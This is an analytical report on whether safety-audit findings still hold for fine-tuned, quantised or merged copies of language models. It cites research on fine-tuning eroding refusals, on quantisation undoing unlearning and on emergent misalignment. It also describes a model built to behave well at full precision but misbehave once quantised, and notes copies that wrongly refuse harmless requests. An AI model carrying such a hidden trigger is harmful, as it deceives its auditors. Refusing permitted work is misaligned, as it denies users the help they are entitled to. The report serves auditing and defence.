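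The averages don't describe ordinary fine-tuning, because Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe models. They also counted the version of Llama that Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, which raises the average loss on the cyberattack score from 0.6 points to 4.8. "Abliterated" normally means that somebody has edited a model's weights to remove refusals, yet the safety score of the model with that name dropped by only 1.9 points. Either the edit had little effect on this model or the benchmarks barely measured its effect.

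In a second group of derivatives, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, the average score for avoiding harmful answers didn't fall. The models got worse mainly by refusing harmless requests more often, which an audit that measured only harmful answers would have missed.

### Medical and customer-service models

Fine-tuning a model for one profession can weaken its refusals while barely changing its knowledge. *SafeTune* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. But its refusal rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 81.5%.

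Customer-service data can do more damage. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned models with up to eight billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages. The average share of clear refusals dropped from 42.6% to single digits, and the drop was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal data.

The average effect was milder in *SafeGene* (2026), where fine-tuning models from five families on everyday tasks raised the success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%. Such an average is little help to an auditor with one particular model, because individual results vary so widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two medical fine-tunes of it on high-risk medical questions. The original gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time, one fine-tune 4.8%, and the other, UltraMedical, 61.2%.

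Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found the opposite for the UltraMedical family. They put models in control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or push a patient out of bed. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles. They compared 14 medical models with the general models they were based on. UltraMedical models did better than their originals, while models from the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe families did worse. Overall, medical training brought no significant safety benefit.

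Both results can be right, because a model may refuse to push a patient out of bed and still give dangerous advice about a drug. But anyone who had read only one result would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other task.

Fine-tuning seems to reduce safety in larger models too. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical ethics in three-turn Japanese conversations. After medical fine-tuning, the safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.40 to 4.85 for Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large.

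There is less evidence on bias. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six safety measures, including equal treatment of demographic groups. The researchers suspect that medical texts contain demographic imbalances and that the training amplified them. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a bias finding for a model can't be assumed to hold for its fine-tuned copy.

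### Other languages and guard models

The language of the fine-tuning data matters too. When researchers translated the same harmless data into nine languages and fine-tuned Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on it, compliance with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings. The effect varied with the training and test languages, and general ability scores didn't predict it. An auditor who retests a model fine-tuned for Thai customer service only in English could therefore miss most of the change.

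Some services also use a guard model to screen requests before they reach the main model. A company may fine-tune the guard on its own material so that it handles the company's subject better. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The share of harmful prompts refused fell from 85% to zero for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, an open-source guard. The researchers attribute this to guard models keeping the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in a few internal features, which training can easily overwrite.

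These percentages come from only 20 harmful prompts, so WildGuard went from seven refusals to one. A response counted as a refusal if it contained certain keywords. The drop for Granite Guardian is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model would now help attackers.

### Incoherent answers and unreliable judges

After fine-tuning, none of Granite Guardian's answers counted as a refusal or as harmful help. Hossain and colleagues describe them as off-topic and incoherent. Critics of this research have noted that fine-tuning can also make chat models answer harmful requests with nonsense, which grading software handles badly.

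Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 20. After fine-tuning, it refuses 50, answers 20 and responds to 30 with gibberish. A grader that treats every non-refusal as unsafe would count 50 unsafe responses, up from 20, while one that checks for usable instructions would still count 20.

Even with a good grader, results can be unstable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), from Canada's National Research Council, found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup could change a model's safety score. It recommends repeating the training several times before drawing conclusions about a method. An auditor may therefore need to test two models separately even if they were made with the same data and nearly the same settings.

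This criticism does not account for the largest losses. A separate measure of how actionable UltraMedical's harmful answers were rose from 1.5 to 47.5, so they were not gibberish. The clinical model in *SafeTune* lost less than two points on multiple-choice medical questions, so it had not broken down in general, although this doesn't prove that its longer answers made sense. Changes of a few points in either direction are much less certain, and some of the disagreement that Khan and colleagues found may come from the benchmarks rather than the models.

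A grader too unreliable to detect a change also can't show that nothing has changed, so its unreliability is no reason to go back to the old finding. Granite Guardian's case is a problem even on the most charitable reading. A guard that produces nonsense has stopped doing its job, whereas a chat model that answers an attacker with nonsense does no harm. The service using the guard will either let every request through or block them all, depending on how it treats an unreadable verdict.

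### Quantised copies

Quantisation uses no training data, and its rounding errors don't push the model toward any particular behaviour, so one would expect it to preserve more findings than fine-tuning does.

Audit findings probably still hold for an 8-bit copy. At the rates measured in the IMMACULATE tests, such a copy would give noticeably different probabilities than the original at about five tokens in a 300-token answer, compared with about 33 for a much smaller substitute model. Many of those five differences wouldn't change the chosen token.

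Losses are easier to see at four bits. Schnabl and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the 16-bit version, though quantisation may not account for the whole drop.

One audit finding can reverse completely in a modified copy even when the average loss is modest. Developers sometimes use training known as unlearning to make a model forget specific material, such as copyrighted books. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that 4-bit quantisation can bring the material back. With unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities, the full-precision models retained 21% of the material on average, and their 4-bit copies retained 83%.

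This happens because unlearning of this kind changes the weights only slightly, and rounding to four bits often removes such a change. The quantised model is then nearly the same as a quantised copy of the original, which had not forgotten the material.

Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantises it. An auditor who tested only the full-precision file would find nothing wrong. Auditors can reuse findings about general ability for an 8-bit copy with little risk, but they should retest any behaviour the developer trained the model to avoid, especially when the copy uses four bits or fewer.

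### Merged copies

Audit results for a merged model can fall outside the range of its two parents' results, as measurements in *SafeTune* show. After fine-tuning the clinical model, the researchers tried to restore its refusals by weight arithmetic. In task arithmetic, software calculates the difference between two models' weights and adds a fraction of it to a third model's weights. If a weight is 0.50 in one model and 0.40 in another, the difference is 0.10, and a strength of 0.2 adds 0.02 to the third model's weight. RESTA is a related method.

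| Model | Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on AdvBench | Medical questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Clinical fine-tune | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| With task arithmetic, strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| With RESTA, strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |

Task arithmetic recovered about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench with almost no downside. RESTA recovered very few, and on AdvBench it made the model worse.

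In a separate run, the researchers applied task arithmetic at full strength. Refusals fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, no better than guessing among four options. Someone who had seen only the results with no correction and with a correction at strength 0.2 would have expected a stronger correction to increase refusals. Both runs used the same components, so an auditor can't predict a merged model's behavior from a list of its parents. The auditor would also need the proportions, and would still have to test the model.

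The people who attempted these repairs measured refusals and chose the strength accordingly. Someone who merges two models to get better fiction or code may never measure refusals.

But repairs can work, as with SafeMerge, another method in *SafeTune*. It mixes the weights layer by layer and restored much of the lost safety in under five seconds, with clinical accuracy essentially unchanged. In *SafeGene*, an add-on adapter reduced the success rate of attacks on fine-tuned models from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the 32.2% of the original models. The old finding would overstate how often attacks succeed on such a copy, which is a harmless error.

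### Small changes to the weights

A small change to the weights does not always mean a small change in behaviour. An auditor can measure the distance between two models in minutes, but a distance below some limit is not enough to justify reusing the findings.

As a counterexample, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that after they set one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero, which they call a super weight, the model could no longer write sensible text and its scores on standard tests dropped to the level of guessing. The damaged model still has about seven billion weights in common with the original. All but one of its tensors would match in a register, and the cosine similarity between the two models would be practically 1.

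An auditor is unlikely to be fooled by this change, because nobody would deploy a model that writes gibberish. Emergent misalignment is more worrying because the model stays fluent. Training on bad examples in one narrow area makes the model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that models based on Qwen 32B gave such answers to open questions 18% to 39% of the time, and that less than 1% of their answers were incoherent. An earlier model of this kind, trained on insecure code, gave such answers only 6% of the time and was incoherent 33% of the time.

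The same researchers produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA, which modifies a table of 16.8 million weights using only 8,192 numbers. An adapter this small can also improve safety. Han and Takahashi built one to strengthen refusals, and it raised the average safety score of the Llama derivatives by about 8.5 points, more than those models had lost on average.

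Part of the reason may be that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, an idea Han and Takahashi mention in their review of earlier research. If a refusal starts with "I" and a helpful answer with "Sure", and the model gives these tokens scores of 5.02 and 5.01, a shift of 0.02 toward "Sure" turns the refusal into an answer. The same shift would make no difference if one token scored far higher than the others.

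Measuring a model's activations instead of its weights doesn't solve the problem. WildGuard had the smallest change in activations of Hossain and colleagues' three guard models, but it lost most of its refusals. In the multilingual experiments, training in other languages often changed the models' activations less than training in English did, but still made some of them comply or refuse far too often.

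Hossain and colleagues argue that centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure that REEF uses, is a better guide than distance. The measure fell to zero for Granite Guardian, but they tested only three models. Other researchers found an average similarity above 0.988 while studying safety failures in which attacks succeeded up to 99% of the time. Low similarity may therefore be a useful warning, but high similarity doesn't show that a model is still safe.

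*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* found that safe behaviour does not sit in directions of its own within the weights, separate from what the model learned for other purposes. An auditor therefore can't isolate the part of the weights responsible for safety and check only that. Adapters like Han and Takahashi's can push a model toward refusing, but they don't give the auditor a separate safety component to compare and declare intact.

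The rule also fails in the other direction, because the rotations described earlier change the weights a lot but barely change the model's answers.

A mathematical guarantee would avoid these surprises by giving the largest change in output that a given change in the weights could cause. For the four-weight model used earlier, the calculation is easy. If no weight changes by more than 0.01 and the input is (2, 1, 0, 1), the output changes by at most

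0.01 × (2 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 0.04.

With 4,096 inputs of size 1, the same formula gives 0.01 × 4,096, or about 41. The effect is this large only if every change pushes the output in the same direction. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical effect is about 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64.

Each further layer weakens the guarantee. If each of the next 31 layers can at most double an error, the worst case grows by a factor of 2^31, or about two billion. Real errors almost never grow this much, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case, so it cannot rule out any answer. A guarantee based on typical errors would be much tighter, but it would assume that the changes are random, whereas training adjusts weights to produce particular effects.

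### Which findings persist

Positive findings about a model's training data and dangerous capabilities still matter for modified copies, but negative ones may no longer be true. If a model was trained on a certain collection of documents, that collection is part of every copy's training history. But a finding that the model never trained on medical records may be false after fine-tuning or merging, since a merged model inherits the training data of all its parents. Similarly, a finding that a model can do something dangerous is a good reason to be careful with its copies, even if one of them fails the same test. Many safety decisions rely on a finding that a model can't do something dangerous, but this may not hold for a fine-tuned copy, because people fine-tune models to make them better at something.

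| Finding about the original | Does it hold for a modified copy? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Usually, and the auditor can check it in the file | Fine-tuning and quantisation keep the network's layout, though new tokens enlarge some tensors and some merges rearrange layers |
| It trained on certain data | Yes, as a fact about the copy's history | Follows from descent |
| It didn't train on certain data | Not after fine-tuning or merging | Both can bring in new data |
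| Knowledge | Often roughly, but not reliably | Medical score from 52.5% to 50.6% in *SafeTune*; average loss of nine points in seven Llama derivatives; general knowledge from 58.9% to 51.4% in a 4-bit copy |
| Capability ceiling | No | Fine-tuning can add abilities; 4-bit copies recovered material that the full-precision models had largely forgotten |
| Refusals | No, and the direction of change is unpredictable | HarmBench refusals from 87.0% to 57.5%; unsafe medical answers from 1.6% to 61.2%; Vikhr-Instruct became safer |
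| Bias | Not safely, though few have measured it | Greater demographic bias in a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B |

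## What can be reused when the hash does not match?

An auditor whose copy isn't in the register can still skip part of a full audit if there is proof of how the copy was made from an audited model. The facts about the original's history still apply, and the auditor can test only what the change may have affected. European Union rules for the most advanced models go further and let a developer skip some evaluations of a new model that is similar enough to an earlier one.

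### Repeating a conversion

Software distributors face a related problem when they want to know whether a program came from its published source code. They solve it with reproducible builds, in which several people compile the same source with the same tools and settings, then compare the hashes of the results. Matching hashes show that nobody tampered with one of the copies. To make the hashes match, developers had to remove whatever varied between builds, such as the date that many tools write into the file.

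An auditor can treat the audited weights as the source code and a quantised file as the compiled program. Liu and Tsai's exact reproductions, described earlier, show that this can work, but the chances of success depend on the method of quantisation:

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the original weights | Identical bytes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rounding, such as Q8_0 in llama.cpp | The program version and settings | Usually |
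| llama.cpp's K-quants, which search for a good scale for each group of weights | The same, and preferably the same kind of processor | Often |
| llama.cpp with an importance matrix, a file that records which weights matter most | The publisher's matrix as well | Often, if the publisher shares the matrix |
| GPTQ and AWQ, which run sample text through the model to decide how to round | The sample text, and the same software and GPU | Less often |

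Hardware can change the hash because some weights fall on a rounding boundary. With a scale of 0.005, a weight of 0.0125 lies exactly halfway between the integers 2 and 3, so a difference in the last digit of the scale decides which integer is stored in the file. A single different integer changes the hash. When this happens, the auditor should repeat the conversion on the same kind of machine the publisher used, because accepting a near match would leave room for tampering.

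Merges are often easier to repeat, because averaging two files requires only those files, their proportions and the software version. Some merging methods drop weights at random, and for these the auditor also needs the random seed.

Some programs, such as bitsandbytes, can quantise a model when they load it. The file on disk is still the audited one, so its hash matches, but the running model has four-bit weights. An auditor who checked only the file would miss this, so the register entry has to record the loading settings too.

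A successful repetition shows that nobody hid anything extra in the quantised file. It doesn't show that the file behaves like the original.

### Checking how a provider fine-tuned a model

Repeating a fine-tune takes as much compute as the first run, and the hash will rarely match on different hardware because rounding differences build up over thousands of steps. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through a company's service can't compare hashes at all because they never receive the weights.

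Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, present a system called AFTUNE that checks parts of the training instead:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model, which an auditor could look up in a register.
2. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks. Each block covers a few layers of the network for a few training steps.
3. During training, the provider saves the numbers at the edges of the blocks, including the weights and the values that pass between layers, and sends the customer their hashes.
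4. After the training, the customer picks some blocks at random.
5. A secure enclave on the provider's side checks the saved numbers for those blocks against the hashes and repeats the calculation. The results have to agree with the saved ones, apart from small rounding differences.

Each block starts with the numbers that ended the previous one, so a provider can't invent one block without creating a mismatch with the blocks next to it. The enclave never has to hold the whole model, and the training itself runs on ordinary GPUs.

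If a provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten blocks would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of exposing it. If it tampered with only one block, the chance would fall to 1%. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest choosing blocks to fit the suspected attack. To find poisoned training data, for example, the customer need only check the block where the data enters the network at each step.

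Training Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples took 63 seconds without AFTUNE and 74 to 86 seconds with it. AFTUNE's records took up 131 to 201 gigabytes, and checking one block took 21 to 76 seconds. One pass through 8,000 examples would therefore produce at least half a terabyte of records, which is a lot to store for a small fine-tune but not prohibitive.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the enclave, but they are far too slow. At the speed given earlier for a model with 13 billion weights, proving the calculations for a million tokens one after another would take about 25 years, and training would also require proving the gradient calculations. VeriLoRA, the one system Jin and colleagues cite for proving language-model training, avoids some of this work by handling only LoRA adapters.

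Both methods prove which data and settings produced the copy. An auditor can use this to confirm, for example, that the fine-tune added no medical records or that nobody planted a hidden instruction in the training data. But even when the proof is valid and the provider trained the model faithfully, training on harmless customer messages can remove most of the model's refusals.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

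To find out whether behaviour has changed, the auditor has to test the copy and compare it with the original. The number of prompts depends on how small a change the auditor wants to detect. Suppose the original gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 2% (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of prompts for each model is

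n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The next bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small changes are expensive to detect:

| Rate in the original | Rate in the copy | Prompts per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
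| 13% | 42.5% (the clinical fine-tune in *SafeTune*) | About 30 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 3% | 6% | 750 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |

If the register kept the original's answers, the auditor only has to run the copy, which halves the work. But if the original has fewer than about 780 results, its rate is too uncertain for the comparison to reach 80% power in the 1% to 2% case, no matter how many new prompts the auditor runs on the copy. The sample entry above, with 500 requests, would be too small.

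Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a difference in their failure rates. If the copy fails wherever the original failed and on another 1% of prompts, a paired test needs only about 800 prompts. Pairing doesn't reduce the number needed if the two models fail on completely different prompts.

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove there is none. With 100 prompts, the auditor would expect one harmful answer from the original and two from the copy, too few to conclude anything. Anyone who wants to reuse the old finding should decide in advance how large a rise would be acceptable, then show that the data rule out a larger one. If both models really have a rate of 1%, ruling out a rise of one percentage point takes about 1,550 prompts per model. Running many tests also increases the number of prompts needed, because each test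 needs a stricter limit on false alarms. With twenty tests and a limit of 0.25% for each, the 2,300 prompts become about 4,400.

Generating 500-token answers to 2,300 single-question prompts would cost less than two dollars at the GPU price Schnabl and colleagues measured, although grading them costs extra. Agent tests cost much more. Runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost an average of $1.84 each, so 2,300 runs would cost about $4,200, roughly what was spent on a whole model for the leaderboard.

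### Tests to repeat every time

The cheap tests are also the ones whose old results are least reliable, so an auditor should always repeat them:

| Test | Reason to repeat it |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, in every language the service supports | Refusals can collapse in one language and hold in another |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Some copies get worse mainly by refusing too much |
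| Anything the developer trained the model to avoid or forget | Four-bit rounding can undo this training |
| Open questions outside the subject of the fine-tuning | Narrow training can make a model hostile in general |
| Dangerous tasks related to the new training data | Fine-tuning can add abilities |

The first three rows matter most for a quantised copy, while a fine-tuned or merged copy needs all five. If the service has a guard model, the auditor should also test it whenever either model changes.

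Google divided its tests in a similar way in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the report published with that model, describes it as based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had undergone a full assessment for severe risks and hadn't reached any of the company's danger thresholds. Google found no meaningful new capabilities in those areas and concluded that the new model was unlikely to reach the thresholds either. It still reran its automated content-safety tests and human red-teaming. The main text test improved by 0.4 percentage points, while the multilingual one got worse by 5.4 points. Google's staff reviewed the failures that the rerun had exposed and found that nearly all were false alarms or not serious.

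### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full the part of the code on severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its Appendix 2 sets out when a developer may rely on an earlier model.

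The earlier model must be a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. It must either have passed a full risk assessment, with the report received by the EU's AI Office, or have already been on the market when the Code came out. The developer must also know the model well. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models and for any others where the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

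A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
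3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The developer must leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. It then doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of a similarly safe model's report either, so outsiders may never see why it skipped the external evaluation.

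If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. An audit register could be faster if each entry named the model whose findings it reused, because withdrawing a finding would then immediately flag every entry that depended on it.

Unlike a hash match, the rule doesn't require the two models to share any weights or even an ancestor, but it does require the developer to test the new one. The rule is weakest on safeguards. The benchmarks measure what the model can do, while a loss of refusals counts only if the developer knows about it or has reason to expect it. The evidence on fine-tuning gives every developer reason to expect it, so the third condition, read honestly, requires new refusal tests.

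The reference can also be weak, because a model released before the Code may never have had the full assessment the Code requires. Benchmarks can also be too small for the comparison. On a test with 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The Code's glossary mentions sample size and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation, but sets no minimum for either.

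Small increases can also accumulate. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that this can happen when companies compare their risks with those of rival products, and it could also happen across a series of similar models. If each release scores two points above the previous one and the developer dismisses the gain every time, the fifth release is ten points above the last fully tested model. Developers can avoid this by comparing each release with that model instead of the previous release.

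### When a developer has to look again

Measure 7.6 of the Code lists reasons to update a model's risk report. They include:

- a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies, for example through more training, new tools or more computing time per answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss that involved the model or a similar one;
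- new evidence that the old tests were misleading, or a material improvement in testing methods.

Most of these can happen while the weights stay the same, so a register that tracked only new hashes would miss them. A developer that deliberately changes a model has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites Appendix 2.2 of the Code as one ground for skipping a six-monthly update. A second ground is that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exception is narrower because it requires that the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed at all. A model that had become more likely to deceive, but no more capable, would meet OpenAI's second ground but not the Code's exception.

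Google uses similar reasoning to Appendix 2 in its model reports, though it doesn't cite it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable. This is sound for dangerous abilities, since a weaker model should be able to do less harm than a stronger one that stayed below the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) is harder to judge. That model scored 54.2% on a test of programming tasks, up from 38.3% for its direct predecessor, and made similar gains on agent tests. Google compared its dangerous abilities with those of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than the predecessor's, and found no material increase. But the published results table leaves out 3.1 Pro, so readers can't check the comparison.

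The Commission has been able to check similarity claims since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that these powers aren't enough, because developers still decide what counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that they made these choices. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that companies' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Similarity claims are therefore most credible within one company's range of models. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular revisions, for instance every two years, so 2027 would be the natural time to tighten the rule.

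### The one-third criterion

Most people who modify a model never come under these rules. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and its *General FAQ* about them, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification. If the original figure is unknown and the modifier can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains.

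The limit doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that when that developer trains a model further, the result is legally the same model, however much computation the training uses. Two files can therefore legally be the same model even if their hashes, weights and behaviour differ.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training computation. Meta trained Llama-3.2-3B on up to nine trillion tokens, and each further token of training takes about the same computation, so the limit would be around three trillion tokens. At 500 tokens each, the 8,000 medical consultations in *SafeTune* would come to four million tokens, about 1/750,000 of the limit. Yet after training on them, the model refused about a third fewer HarmBench prompts.

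The criterion still has advantages. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and two people with the same figures will get the same answer. A rule based on behaviour would require every small company to run safety tests to find out whether the rule applied. Hundreds of new derivatives appear every day, more than the AI Office could review. The European Commission set the limit high to spare most developers, and notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

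Another approach puts the burden on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists among the options requiring developers to prevent fine-tuning that exceeds a certain amount of computation, or that would weaken a model's safeguards. The second requirement addresses the actual problem, but nobody can enforce it once the weights are public. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Commission never clearly defined what a model is, so the present rules leave it uncertain whether anyone is responsible for certain modified models.

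The one-third criterion is a defensible way to decide who has to file documents, but an auditor cannot use it to judge whether old findings still hold.

### How security certifiers handle changed products

Certifiers of security products have dealt with this problem for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for products such as smart cards and firewalls, a laboratory examines one exact version of a product and a certification body approves it. Every later update would need a new certificate if there weren't a procedure for changes, called assurance continuity:

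1. The manufacturer writes an impact analysis that lists the changes since the certified version and explains how each one affects the evidence behind the certificate.
2. The certification body decides whether the changes are minor or major.
3. After minor changes, it adds the new version to the certificate's public record without a new evaluation.
4. After major changes, a laboratory evaluates the product again, but can reuse earlier results that the changes didn't affect.

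Whether a change is major depends on its effect on security, not its size. One altered line in a password check can be major, while a redesigned menu may be minor. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one. Adding a version to the record doesn't mean anyone has tested it against attacks discovered since the original certificate was issued. The manufacturer has to request a separate reassessment for that.

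An audit register could copy most of this, including the independent decision. Under the EU Code, the developer itself decides that its new model is similar enough, and the AI Office can only question the decision afterwards. The impact analysis is harder to copy. Engineers can trace which parts of a program use a changed line, but nobody can yet tell from a set of changed weights which behaviours they affect. For AI models, the difference tests have to replace the impact analysis.

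### A decision procedure

An auditor can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare the file hashes with the register, then the canonical tensor hashes. If either matches and the other conditions for reuse hold, accept the findings and stop.
2. Establish where the copy came from. Repeat the conversion if possible. Otherwise ask for training records, or use a fingerprint test. If the origin remains unclear, do a full audit.
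3. Accept the findings that follow from the origin, such as the original's training history, and check the architecture in the file.
4. Do a full audit if the copy has an unaudited parent, or if somebody has since discredited the original's findings.
5. Set the largest acceptable change for each remaining finding, then run the difference tests under the conditions in which people will use the copy.
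6. Keep the findings that stay within their limits, and audit the other areas from the beginning. Give the copy its own register entry, with a link to the original.

The invented model from the sample entry, Heron-8B-Chat, can show what this involves.

In the earlier example, a company had joined the model's four shards into one file. The weights were still an exact copy, and only the system prompt differed from the register entry. If the prompt matches too, the auditor can accept the old findings after a minute of computing and a check for newer attacks.

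Suppose a publisher offers a four-bit quantised copy of a model in GGUF format and has recorded the program version and settings. The auditor repeats the conversion and gets the same hash, so the copy's origin is certain. The old refusal test had only 500 prompts, so the auditor decides to give both models 2,300 new ones and to accept a rise in harmful answers of up to two percentage points. The original gives harmful answers to 69 prompts (3.0%) and the copy to 76 (3.3%). The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 1.3, which is within the limit, so the refusal finding stands. The auditor still has to repeat the other tests for quantised copies, especially for anything the developer trained the model to forget.

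**A medical fine-tune.** A clinic's supplier has trained the model on 8,000 consultations. The auditor can't reproduce the file, but the supplier's records and a fingerprint test both indicate that it was made from Heron-8B-Chat. The auditor can reuse the information about the architecture and the original's training history. If refusals have fallen as far as they did in *SafeTune*, the first hundred prompts will probably show it, and the auditor can stop comparing and begin a full safety audit. That audit also has to cover dangerous advice about drugs and symptoms, which the old one didn't test. If the old audit found that the model can't carry out cyberattacks, and a short benchmark shows no improvement in programming, the auditor may be able to keep that finding, but nearly all the other work will be new.
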